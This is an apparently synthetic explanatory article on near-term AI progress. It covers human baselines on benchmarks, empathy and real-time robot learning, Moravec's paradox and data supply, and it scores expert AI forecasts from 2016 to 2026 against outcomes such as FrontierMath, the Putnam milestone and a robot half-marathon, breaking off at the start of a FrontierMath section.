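# Near-term AI progress: human-level benchmarks, empathy and real-time learning

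## The forecast and the reasons given for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers track progress mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare AI systems with each other or with people who have done the same tasks. Scores rose fast in the 2010s, especially in labelling photographs and transcribing speech. Most of the gain came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program built from simple arithmetic units and loosely inspired by the brain. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to fit a large body of data.

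Those results led to a forecast with two parts. Machines would soon match people on one test after another, but getting machines to deal with people, and building robots that learn as they act, would stay hard for much longer. Various people stated one part or the other between 2016 and 2018, and they did not all agree on which tasks would stay hard.

### What people predicted

On 27 April 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told investors that computers could become better than people at seeing, hearing and language within five to ten years, or between 2021 and 2026. He added that this did not mean computers "will be thinking or be generally better" (Facebook, *Q1 FY2016 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2016). He wanted better perception because Facebook's systems chose what to show people without understanding what was in a photo or a linked article.

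Ng (2016), in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, told executives that AI could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Examples include spotting suspicious behaviour in a security video and seeing that a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Andrew Ng led the AI team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and his one-second rule became a popular summary of what deep learning was good for. He did not write that a ten-second task was out of reach, though he did write that human intelligence does much more than turn an input into a simple response.

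Apoorv Saxena, a product manager at Google, nearly gave both halves of the forecast in a 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. He said computers already transcribed speech better than humans, and chatbots would soon handle narrow jobs like ordering a pizza. An assistant that acted as your psychiatrist was "much further out", he said, because AI would lack the necessary understanding of human knowledge and emotions for the foreseeable future. He was also unimpressed by how machines learned, saying that a child can tell cats from dogs after seeing two cats, while an AI system needed tens of thousands of pictures. But he was hopeful about robotics, which he named as a field to watch over the following one to two years.

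The gloomiest list came from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had been programming robot arms since 1977. In 2018 Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, picked seven things that AI could hardly do at all:

- perceive the world as people do
- handle objects
- read a book
- diagnose and repair faults
- relate behaviour to maps
- write or debug a program
- bond with humans

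Brooks shared the forecast's pessimism about robots but not its optimism about tests. The gripper his company sold in 2017 was good evidence of slow progress in handling objects, because it had the same basic design as the one he had used forty years earlier, with two parallel fingers that slide together and apart. But reading and programming are on the list too, and a machine can do both without a body or a human companion. Brooks said programming was "not even in the same galaxy" as existing AI, and he was confident that no program would meet the requirements for an MIT degree within fifty years.

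Hiroshi Yamakawa, who directed the AI laboratory of the Japanese internet company Dwango, distinguished "adult" from "child" intelligence in an interview with the Future of Life Institute (*Full Transcript*, 2017). Adult intelligence is logic and calculation, for which programmers can write down the rules and at which machines had often beaten people. Child intelligence is what a small child uses when learning to recognise objects or move things, and nobody can write down the rules for it. Yamakawa thought deep learning had just made child intelligence possible, by learning from large amounts of data, and that the remaining problem was to combine the two kinds. He also mentioned an AI that looks after children, which would need to understand their feelings. He used this example to argue for modelling AI on the human brain, and did not say that such a machine would come late. His organisation's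 target for general, human-like AI was about 2030.

These remarks come from individuals, several of them with products to sell. A 2016 survey, in which AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks, is a better record of what the field expected.

### What training changes and what stays fixed

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains training in plain terms. You feed the network an input, compare its output with the correct one, adjust the weights slightly to shrink the difference, and repeat this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the correct output is whatever comes next, so a single page yields many examples. For a robot, the input might be camera images and joint positions, and the correct output is the movement a human operator made at that moment.

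Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with trial and reward. The system attempts a task, and a program or a person scores the attempt. Training then strengthens whatever led to a good score.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. If you correct a chatbot and it then gets the point right, it has not learned in the sense above. Your correction has become part of its context, the text and other input that the model can take into account while answering. The correction is lost when the conversation closes unless it has been saved by the harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Continual learning requires more than this, because the system has to get better from experience after deployment and keep its earlier abilities.

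Real-time learning in robots is easy to confuse with real-time control. Real-time control means reacting fast enough to a changing situation with skills the robot already has, while real-time learning means acquiring or improving a skill during the activity. In *Founder of Chinese startup Spirit AI says robot brains set for 2027*, Reuters reported in September 2026 that Chinese humanoid robots could sprint, dance and do backflips on command, which is an example of real-time control. According to *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, the American company Figure taught its robot to walk by having a virtual copy try millions of times in a physics simulator, and this learning finished before the physical robot took a step.

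*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), a much older essay, gives a good illustration of real-time learning: a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef for Stroganoff. The robot's program offers alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, each with a number for how desirable it is. After a collision, a "pain" routine lowers the numbers of the choices just made. After many collisions, the robot learns to use its other hand in that kitchen, without help from the manufacturer. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tentatively expected this machine between 2010 and 2020.

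### When a score counts as human-level

A claim that a machine has reached "human level" depends on a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people got on the same benchmark under stated conditions. The baseline depends heavily on who those people were. Saxena said in his interview that computers transcribed speech better than humans, and a few answers later that they were better than the best humans, which is a much bigger claim. Time and tools matter as well, since a mathematician with a week and a library would set a different baseline from a student with an hour and a pencil.

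The score also depends on how many tries a system gets and how they are counted. A system that gets each problem right half the time, with each try independent of the last, scores 50% on a single try. With ten tries, the same system scores 99.9% if one success is enough to count a problem as solved, and 0.1% if all ten must succeed.

Even a fair comparison can mislead people about what the machine can do. Brooks's example is a program by James Slagle that outperformed MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam in 1961. A student who passes that exam almost certainly understands much of the related material, because the examiners designed it around how humans learn. Slagle's program could do the integrals and nothing else. Brooks's point applies to any test designed for people, though it weakens as one system passes many unrelated tests. A benchmark also stops being informative once the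 best systems all score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation.

Robots need to be assessed on further measures. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked at reliability, speed, cost and adaptability, and warned that a robot that seems to have mastered a task in a demonstration may fail easily in deployment.

### Recognising feelings, responding to them, having them

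"Empathy" covers several abilities, and an early robot shows that a machine can have some without others. Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a mechanical head with moving ears and eyelids, for the doctorate she defended in 2000. It understood no English and spoke nonsense syllables. Brooks, her supervisor, describes two of her videos. In one, members of the laboratory praise, scold and soothe the robot, and it picks up the tone of voice and changes its expression to suit. In the other, a man who has never interacted with Kismet tells it that he wants to show it his watch. Kismet looks when he taps the watch, and they take turns speaking. When the robot pulls back, he asks whether he is too close.

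Picking up the scolding tone is recognition. Psychologists call this ability empathic accuracy, which is how correctly an observer infers what another person feels, checked against that person's own report. Getting the man to behave as though he had company depends on the response, which is usually measured by perceived empathy, or how understood and cared for a person says a reply makes them feel. A machine can do well at one and badly at the other. Yamakawa's childcare AI would need to recognise what a child feels before the child can put it into words, and Saxena's artificial psychiatrist would also need to respond well.

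Having feelings is a separate matter. When dogs and their owners hold eye contact, the hormone oxytocin rises in both. Brooks said he was quite sure it had not risen in Kismet. The tests of empathy discussed below measure recognition and response, not whether a machine feels anything.

### Moravec's paradox

People often give four reasons for expecting the divide. All four suggest that robots will have trouble using their hands, so clumsy robots are weak evidence for any one reason in particular. Walking and written sympathy are better tests because the reasons lead to different predictions about them.

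The oldest of these reasons is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse. By 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In 1991 Moravec estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a human being at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

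Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both superbly, and we never notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and we are bad at it. It looks impressive only because, until recently, nothing else could do it. If this is right, machines should master mathematics well before housework. Reading faces and voices is old too, so one could extend the argument to empathy, although Moravec does not do so in his essay.

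Moravec's paradox is hard to reconcile with Ng's one-second rule. Moravec thought effortless skills such as recognising a pedestrian were the hardest for machines, but Ng thought this kind of skill could soon be automated. Yamakawa saw this conflict in 2017, so he described the paradox as an obstacle that deep learning had begun to remove.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further, arguing in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would sample tasks of every kind and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers instead discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and those that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs. The remaining tasks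 will look like a paradox whether or not there is one. Narayanan also points to computer vision, which was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning brought a sudden jump around 2012.

His selection argument seems right as an objection to Moravec's paradox as a law about all tasks. It is weaker against a narrower claim about the tasks people care about, such as mathematics tests and folding laundry. The vision example is stronger evidence against Moravec, because Moravec's explanation applied fully to vision and the difficulty went away anyway.

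### The supply of data

Ng called the need for data the Achilles' heel of deep learning. A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. In Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (2016), the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that such systems were right where they had plenty of data but failed where they had little. If so, machines should do well wherever people have already left a large record.

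Text is plentiful. Potter cites a 2024 estimate that the usable stock is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest models train on tens of trillions. There is no similar stock of data for robots, which need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the internet does not contain those commands. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data from teleoperation, where a human steers the robot through a task by remote control, came to about one year.

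The second figure was soon out of date. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI announced a robot model trained on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years of continuous operation, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. In September 2026 City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data* reported a collection of over a million hours, or about 114 years. The chip maker NVIDIA also has a million hours and released a tenth of it in November, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). Goldberg's figure for text and images is still nearly 900 times as large as a million hours, though the comparison is rough.

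Both million-hour collections also record people rather than robots. O'Shei notes that video of a human hand shows what the person was trying to do, but not the forces at each joint or the limits of a particular gripper. NVIDIA added head and hand tracking to make the movements easier to translate to robots, and Maniformer's wearable devices record touch. Open data is far scarcer. Understanding AI put the largest public dataset of robots performing tasks at 3,500 hours, or about five months of continuous recording.

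The variety of the training data matters as well as the amount. Goldberg's own company had gathered 22 years of data from robots, but it covered only parcel sorting. He is confident that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only how soon.

By the same reasoning, some parts of empathy should come earlier than others. People have written a vast amount of advice and consolation online, so AI should learn to write kind replies early. Supporting someone over a long period should come later, because complete records of how one person supported another over a year are rare.

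### Checkable answers

A program can mark the answer to a sum, or run a piece of software and check whether it passes its tests. Because these checks can be done easily by machine, their results can serve as rewards in training. Narayanan speculates that the real limit on AI reasoning is a lack of such checks. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from the result of each one, whereas an AI that wrote millions of legal arguments would have no immediate way to find out which were good.

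This puts the boundary in a new place. Moravec's separates thinking from moving, and Narayanan's separates some kinds of thinking from others, such as chess from law. Someone who accepted the new boundary in 2017 would have predicted more progress in mathematics and programming than in psychiatry. Finding out whether a reply made someone feel understood requires asking them, which is slow and costs money. Even then, they can only report how the reply felt, which may not reflect how much it helped.

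Narayanan published the argument after machines had already done well on many checkable tasks, so it deserves less credit for explaining those successes than for correctly predicting later results.

### The cost and speed of trials

Some tasks are hard to practise even though success is easy to measure. A robot learning to hammer a nail by starting with random movements may swing millions of times without hitting it, which leaves no success to reward. Understanding AI describes a 2017 attempt to teach this skill in simulation. Rewarding only the finished job did not work. With extra points for partial progress, learning took 50 hours and produced an awkward grip. When the researchers supplied 25 human demonstrations, learning took about six hours.

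Learning by trial and error is more practical when a machine can run many trials quickly. Google DeepMind's Go program played millions of games against itself, and Figure said that its simulator produced years of walking practice in a few hours. A simulator can imitate a walking robot well enough for the skill to carry over to the real one, but it often can't do the same for hands. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Gao Yang, chief scientist of the robot firm Spirit AI, told Reuters that simulators cope with rigid objects but still have trouble with flexible ones such as electric cables. Some researchers hope that enough variety in simulation will solve these problems. A team at the Allen Institute for AI trained a robot on 94,200 simulated environments, and it could put a real apple on a plate, but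 the team did not try cloth or rope.

By this argument, walking comes early in robotics and handling objects comes late, whereas Moravec would have called both hard. The argument also applies to people, because they can't be sped up a thousandfold. Testing one comforting message takes a minute, but testing six months of support takes six months.

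## How earlier forecasts turned out

In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to fold laundry, win at poker, write a school essay and do 29 other tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the group expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 within ten years. Those ten years have now passed, so most of the list can be checked.

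### The 2016 survey

The team contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% of them responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views about the future of AI might otherwise have been more likely to respond. Those who didn't respond were somewhat more senior, with about 11 years in the field compared with 9 for those who did.

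The choice of conferences is a bigger worry for forecasts about robots, because many of the people estimating when a laundry robot would arrive had probably never built a robot. Grace and colleagues checked their results against a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. His roboticists expected human-level AI in 2065 and his other AI experts in 2061, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers. Those dates are close, but they don't show whether roboticists would have given a different date for the laundry robot.

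A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Most milestones had a detailed description. For example, the laundry robot had to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Each researcher saw only some of the milestones, so the laundry forecast comes from 30 people and the forecast for the video game StarCraft II comes from 24.

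Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a set number of years. The two questions should have produced matching answers but often did not. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that later scored the forecasts, gives the example of an AI composing a top-40 hit. The typical respondent to the first question said this would have a 50% chance in ten years, but the typical respondent to the second put the chance within ten years at 27.5%.

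Grace's team got a single date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and taking the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

Wording made the most difference to the broadest question. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but for every *occupation* the date was 2138. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The narrower milestones are more useful because respondents knew what they were being asked to predict.

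### Twelve milestones in December 2026

The published scorings of the whole list are from 2023. They are still enough to judge some of the forecasts, because any milestone forecast for 2022 that had not been reached by 2023 was late. The first six milestones in the table involve games, writing and mathematics, and the last six are wholly or partly physical tasks.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Status in December 2026 |
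|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Late (still unmet in 2023) |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Late (still unmet in 2023) |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades at school | 2026 | Met in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US undergraduate mathematics contest | 2050 | Met, judging by harder feats in 2026 |
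| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | Proofs met in 2026; choice of theorems unclear |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late (still unmet in 2023) |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Probably late (still unmet in 2023) |
| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | Feasible by April 2026 |
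| Do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply | 2053 | Not yet due |

Most of the 2023 verdicts come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which the writer Scott Alexander graded all 32 milestones. The poker milestone was easy to judge, since a program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019. The essay milestone was harder to judge, and assessments of it differed. Rethink Priorities said in February 2023 that AI had not met it, partly because a teacher had given two history essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or less, but Alexander graded it as met.

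The 2016 forecast failed worst on mathematics. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. That contest is for school pupils, but AI's research results go far beyond the Putnam. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The milestone also requires the machine to come up with its own theorems, and solving problems that people have already posed does not show that it can.

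The race is the surprise among the physical tasks. At a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in April 2026, a two-legged robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds without remote control. The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds, and the previous year's winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes. The Honor robot averaged 25.1 km/h, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). At that pace, it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance.

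The Honor robot is specialised for running, with simple blade-like appendages instead of hands and a liquid-cooling system adapted from the company's phones. Most of its competitors were less independent. Only about 40% of the robots navigated the course on their own, one fell at the line and another hit a barrier, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

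The results so far slightly suggest that physical milestones run later than the others, as the old forecast implied. Three of the six physical milestones are not yet due. Of the other three, laundry was late, LEGO was probably late and the race was early. Of the six milestones in games, writing and mathematics, two were late and four were early, two of those by decades. A different verdict on LEGO alone would remove much of the difference, and three cases are too few to support any conclusion about robots in general. Choosing other milestones from the survey would not help, because laundry, LEGO and the race are the only three of the 32 that need a robot.

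The two late milestones in the first group also count against a simple split between thinking and moving, because a program can play Angry Birds without controlling a robot. They may be late because few labs were interested. The forecasts were meant to cover what was feasible, whether or not anyone tried it, but a grader can only go by what labs have actually done. Lack of interest is a less likely explanation for laundry, since a machine that folded clothes as fast as a shop employee would have plenty of buyers.

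### The Brier score

Unlike grading a forecast as early or late, the Brier score takes the forecaster's confidence into account. For each event, you take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all events. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Rethink Priorities applied this method to the 2016 milestones in February 2023, using the answers from people who had named years. The method rounds each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards. The poker milestone counts as a 90% forecast and was met, so its penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Laundry counts as 50% and was not met, so its penalty is 0.25. Transcribing speech as well as a typical person counts as 10%, and Rethink Priorities judged that it had been met, so its penalty is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The three penalties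 average 0.36.

The experts' average score over all 32 milestones was 0.21 (lower is better). Rethink Priorities first published 0.19, then changed two verdicts after readers objected. It changed StarCraft from met to unmet because a program had beaten the champion Serral only when he played under heavy restrictions. It changed explaining a machine's moves in a computer game from unmet to met after ChatGPT proved able to do it. The StarCraft change did not affect the average, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The whole correction came from the other milestone, whose score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. With so few milestones, one debatable verdict can noticeably change the average.

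The experts' score of 0.21 was better than the 0.26 they would have scored if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or the 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Their general sense of pace was therefore about right. They expected around nine milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened.

The experts did much less well at predicting which milestones would be met. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 would be met, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. Rethink Priorities rates the experts more favorably because randomly swapping their forecasts among the milestones produced a worse score, 0.31. But that was a single random draw, and the average over many draws, with the same rounding, would be about 0.27.

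The experts gave seven milestones about an even chance of being reached by then. Three were reached: sorting long lists of numbers, grouping images of unfamiliar objects, and answering factual questions. The other four were not: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games within 20 minutes, and laundry. Rethink Priorities likewise concluded that text and code had progressed faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

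### How later surveys moved the dates

The first panel's good result on overall pace may have been partly luck. Grace repeated the survey with the same questions in the summer of 2022, and Alexander found that the new panel did far worse. Nine milestones had happened by the time he graded the forecasts, all earlier than the panel had predicted. Some had already happened when the panel answered, including the poker milestone, which the panel put in 2027, eight years after Pluribus met it. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

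Alexander's explanation is that researchers tend to estimate the same number of years whatever year it is. A medium-hard task feels five to ten years away, so that is what they say. In 2016 that happened to be right for many tasks, but by 2022 some of the same tasks were months away or already done. The forecast dates partly support him. If researchers had kept giving the same number of years, the dates would have moved six years later between the surveys. The median change was three years.

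The changes also differed by subject, which matters for the two-part forecast. The panels' median date for matching the best Putnam entrants moved from 2051 to 2027, and the one for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. (These medians include only people who named years, so they differ slightly from the dates in the table.) Laundry slipped from 2021 to 2027 and the 5 km race from 2026 to 2032. Researchers had become much more hopeful about mathematics but did not expect capable robots any sooner. They were right to move the mathematics dates earlier, though their new date for theorems was still too late, and their original date for the race was correct.

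The third round took place in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had become famous. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses. The organisers offered each participant $50, and 15% of those they reached replied, according to their own account in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

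The forecast date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, after shifting by only one year in the previous six. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. This is odd, since doing every task includes doing those 32. Perhaps ChatGPT changed the researchers' general mood more than their view of any particular task.

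The wording of the question still made a large difference. People who named a year put the date when AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is bigger than the 13-year shift, but the shift is probably real, because even 34 years is shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022.

The 2023 panel also expected machines to do some physical work before some work done on paper. It forecast that a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, or about 2040, prove publishable theorems in 22 years, and solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem in 27. The mathematics came first instead.

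A fourth round followed in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. Only 10% of those invited responded. The organisers think they probably heard from too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey drew its names from. Those researchers would have seen unreleased models, so hearing from too few of them may have made the forecast dates later. Todd notes that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous unsolved problem until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one 21 months after the survey.

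### Forecasting benchmarks one year ahead

One-year forecasts have less time to go wrong than longer ones. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers.

These respondents were very different from Grace's. Most came from AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If their general outlook influenced their answers, they should have guessed too high.

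| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

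The forecasts were good overall. The forecasters correctly expected AI to pass the human expert score of 1 on RE-Bench within the year, and they came within a point on FrontierMath. Their forecasts were too low by 20 points on Cybench and almost 13 on OSWorld, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look slightly more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The combined forecast of 40% was nearly perfect because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

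Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. A major update in July 2025 also changed most of the benchmark's tasks, so the scores from the start and end of the year are not strictly comparable.

Some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others said only that the benchmark looked hard, without extrapolating the existing trend. For SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected companies to push the score up because they liked to advertise it.

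The forecasters could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, 86% or 87% of the intervals contained it, so the forecasters were slightly underconfident. The share was 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench.

Forecasters did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their intervals contained the actual figure. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, so the main mistake was underestimating growth.

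Forecasters who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, is much harsher on forecasters. In October 2026 he reviewed the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done well.

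Many of Todd's examples come from a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

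In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI seems to have solved one about ten months after the paper came out. That would not make the 60% forecast wrong, but the 2040 deadline suggests that few on the panel expected it so soon.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread percentages. When a benchmark score doubles at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, so someone who has just seen a two-point gain and expects another will guess far too low.

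AI Digest's forecasters did well, but they were looking only one year ahead and were unusually enthusiastic about AI to begin with. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, although he had several more months of evidence. A group that leans towards fast progress will look skilful when progress is fast, but the same forecasts would have looked foolish if progress had been slow.

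Todd also has a stake in finding that everyone was too cautious. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. He chose which forecasts to discuss, but he does report misses in the other direction, including his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026, which looks too high. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

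Even the most aggressive forecasts were not far off. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and improves explosively, had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Todd estimates that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of them also wrote the scenario. They based the claim on a loose estimate that Anthropic's progress is about twice its historical rate, and they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

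Over a longer record, forecasters look less consistently overcautious. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A success rate near half is respectable for bold predictions about particular events, though the forecasters graded themselves.

### Few forecasts about robots or people

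Todd's examples and nearly all of AI Digest's questions are about software, mathematics and money. Forecasters have seldom tested the other half of the old prediction, that machines would struggle to deal with people and to learn in the physical world.

In the 2016 survey, the milestone closest to a social one was a telephone banking service that worked as well as human staff "without annoying customers more than humans". The forecast was 2024, and both Rethink Priorities and Alexander judged it unmet in 2023. It is a modest test of dealing with people, since bank customers mostly have routine requests. None of the survey's milestones involved comforting someone or noticing that they were upset.

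The 2023 survey indirectly suggests that respondents did not generally see human contact as the hardest thing to automate. If they had, one would expect many of them to name therapists or nursery teachers when giving an occupation that they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Many AI researchers apparently thought that jobs like their own would be among the last to be automated.

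In its one question about a social skill, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April, so the question never got an answer. The expert panel also forecast that AI will provide daily companionship for 15% of adults by 2030, about 2.5 times the level when the experts answered. That forecast can't be checked for years, and it measures demand for AI companions more than their quality.

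The best test so far is a small one from Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 its author gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which means finding a date, tracking replies, and ordering food and a cake within a budget. The author gave only a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding for 100 guests, which involves negotiating with caterers and photographers. By August the author considered AI's progress in mathematics well ahead of the January predictions. It was still unclear whether AI could organise the party, because every component seemed to exist but nobody had publicly shown AI doing the whole task. The wedding was clearly still out of reach, which the author blamed on unreliability and poor judgement.

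## FrontierMath: how a hard benchmark was solved

FrontierMath is a set of a few hundred very hard mathematics problems. The best AI system solved 2% of them in late 2024 and 94% by September 2026, which is one of the clearest successes for the optimistic half of the old forecast. By then AI was also settling questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which is better evidence of ability than any test score.

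### The problems and the marking

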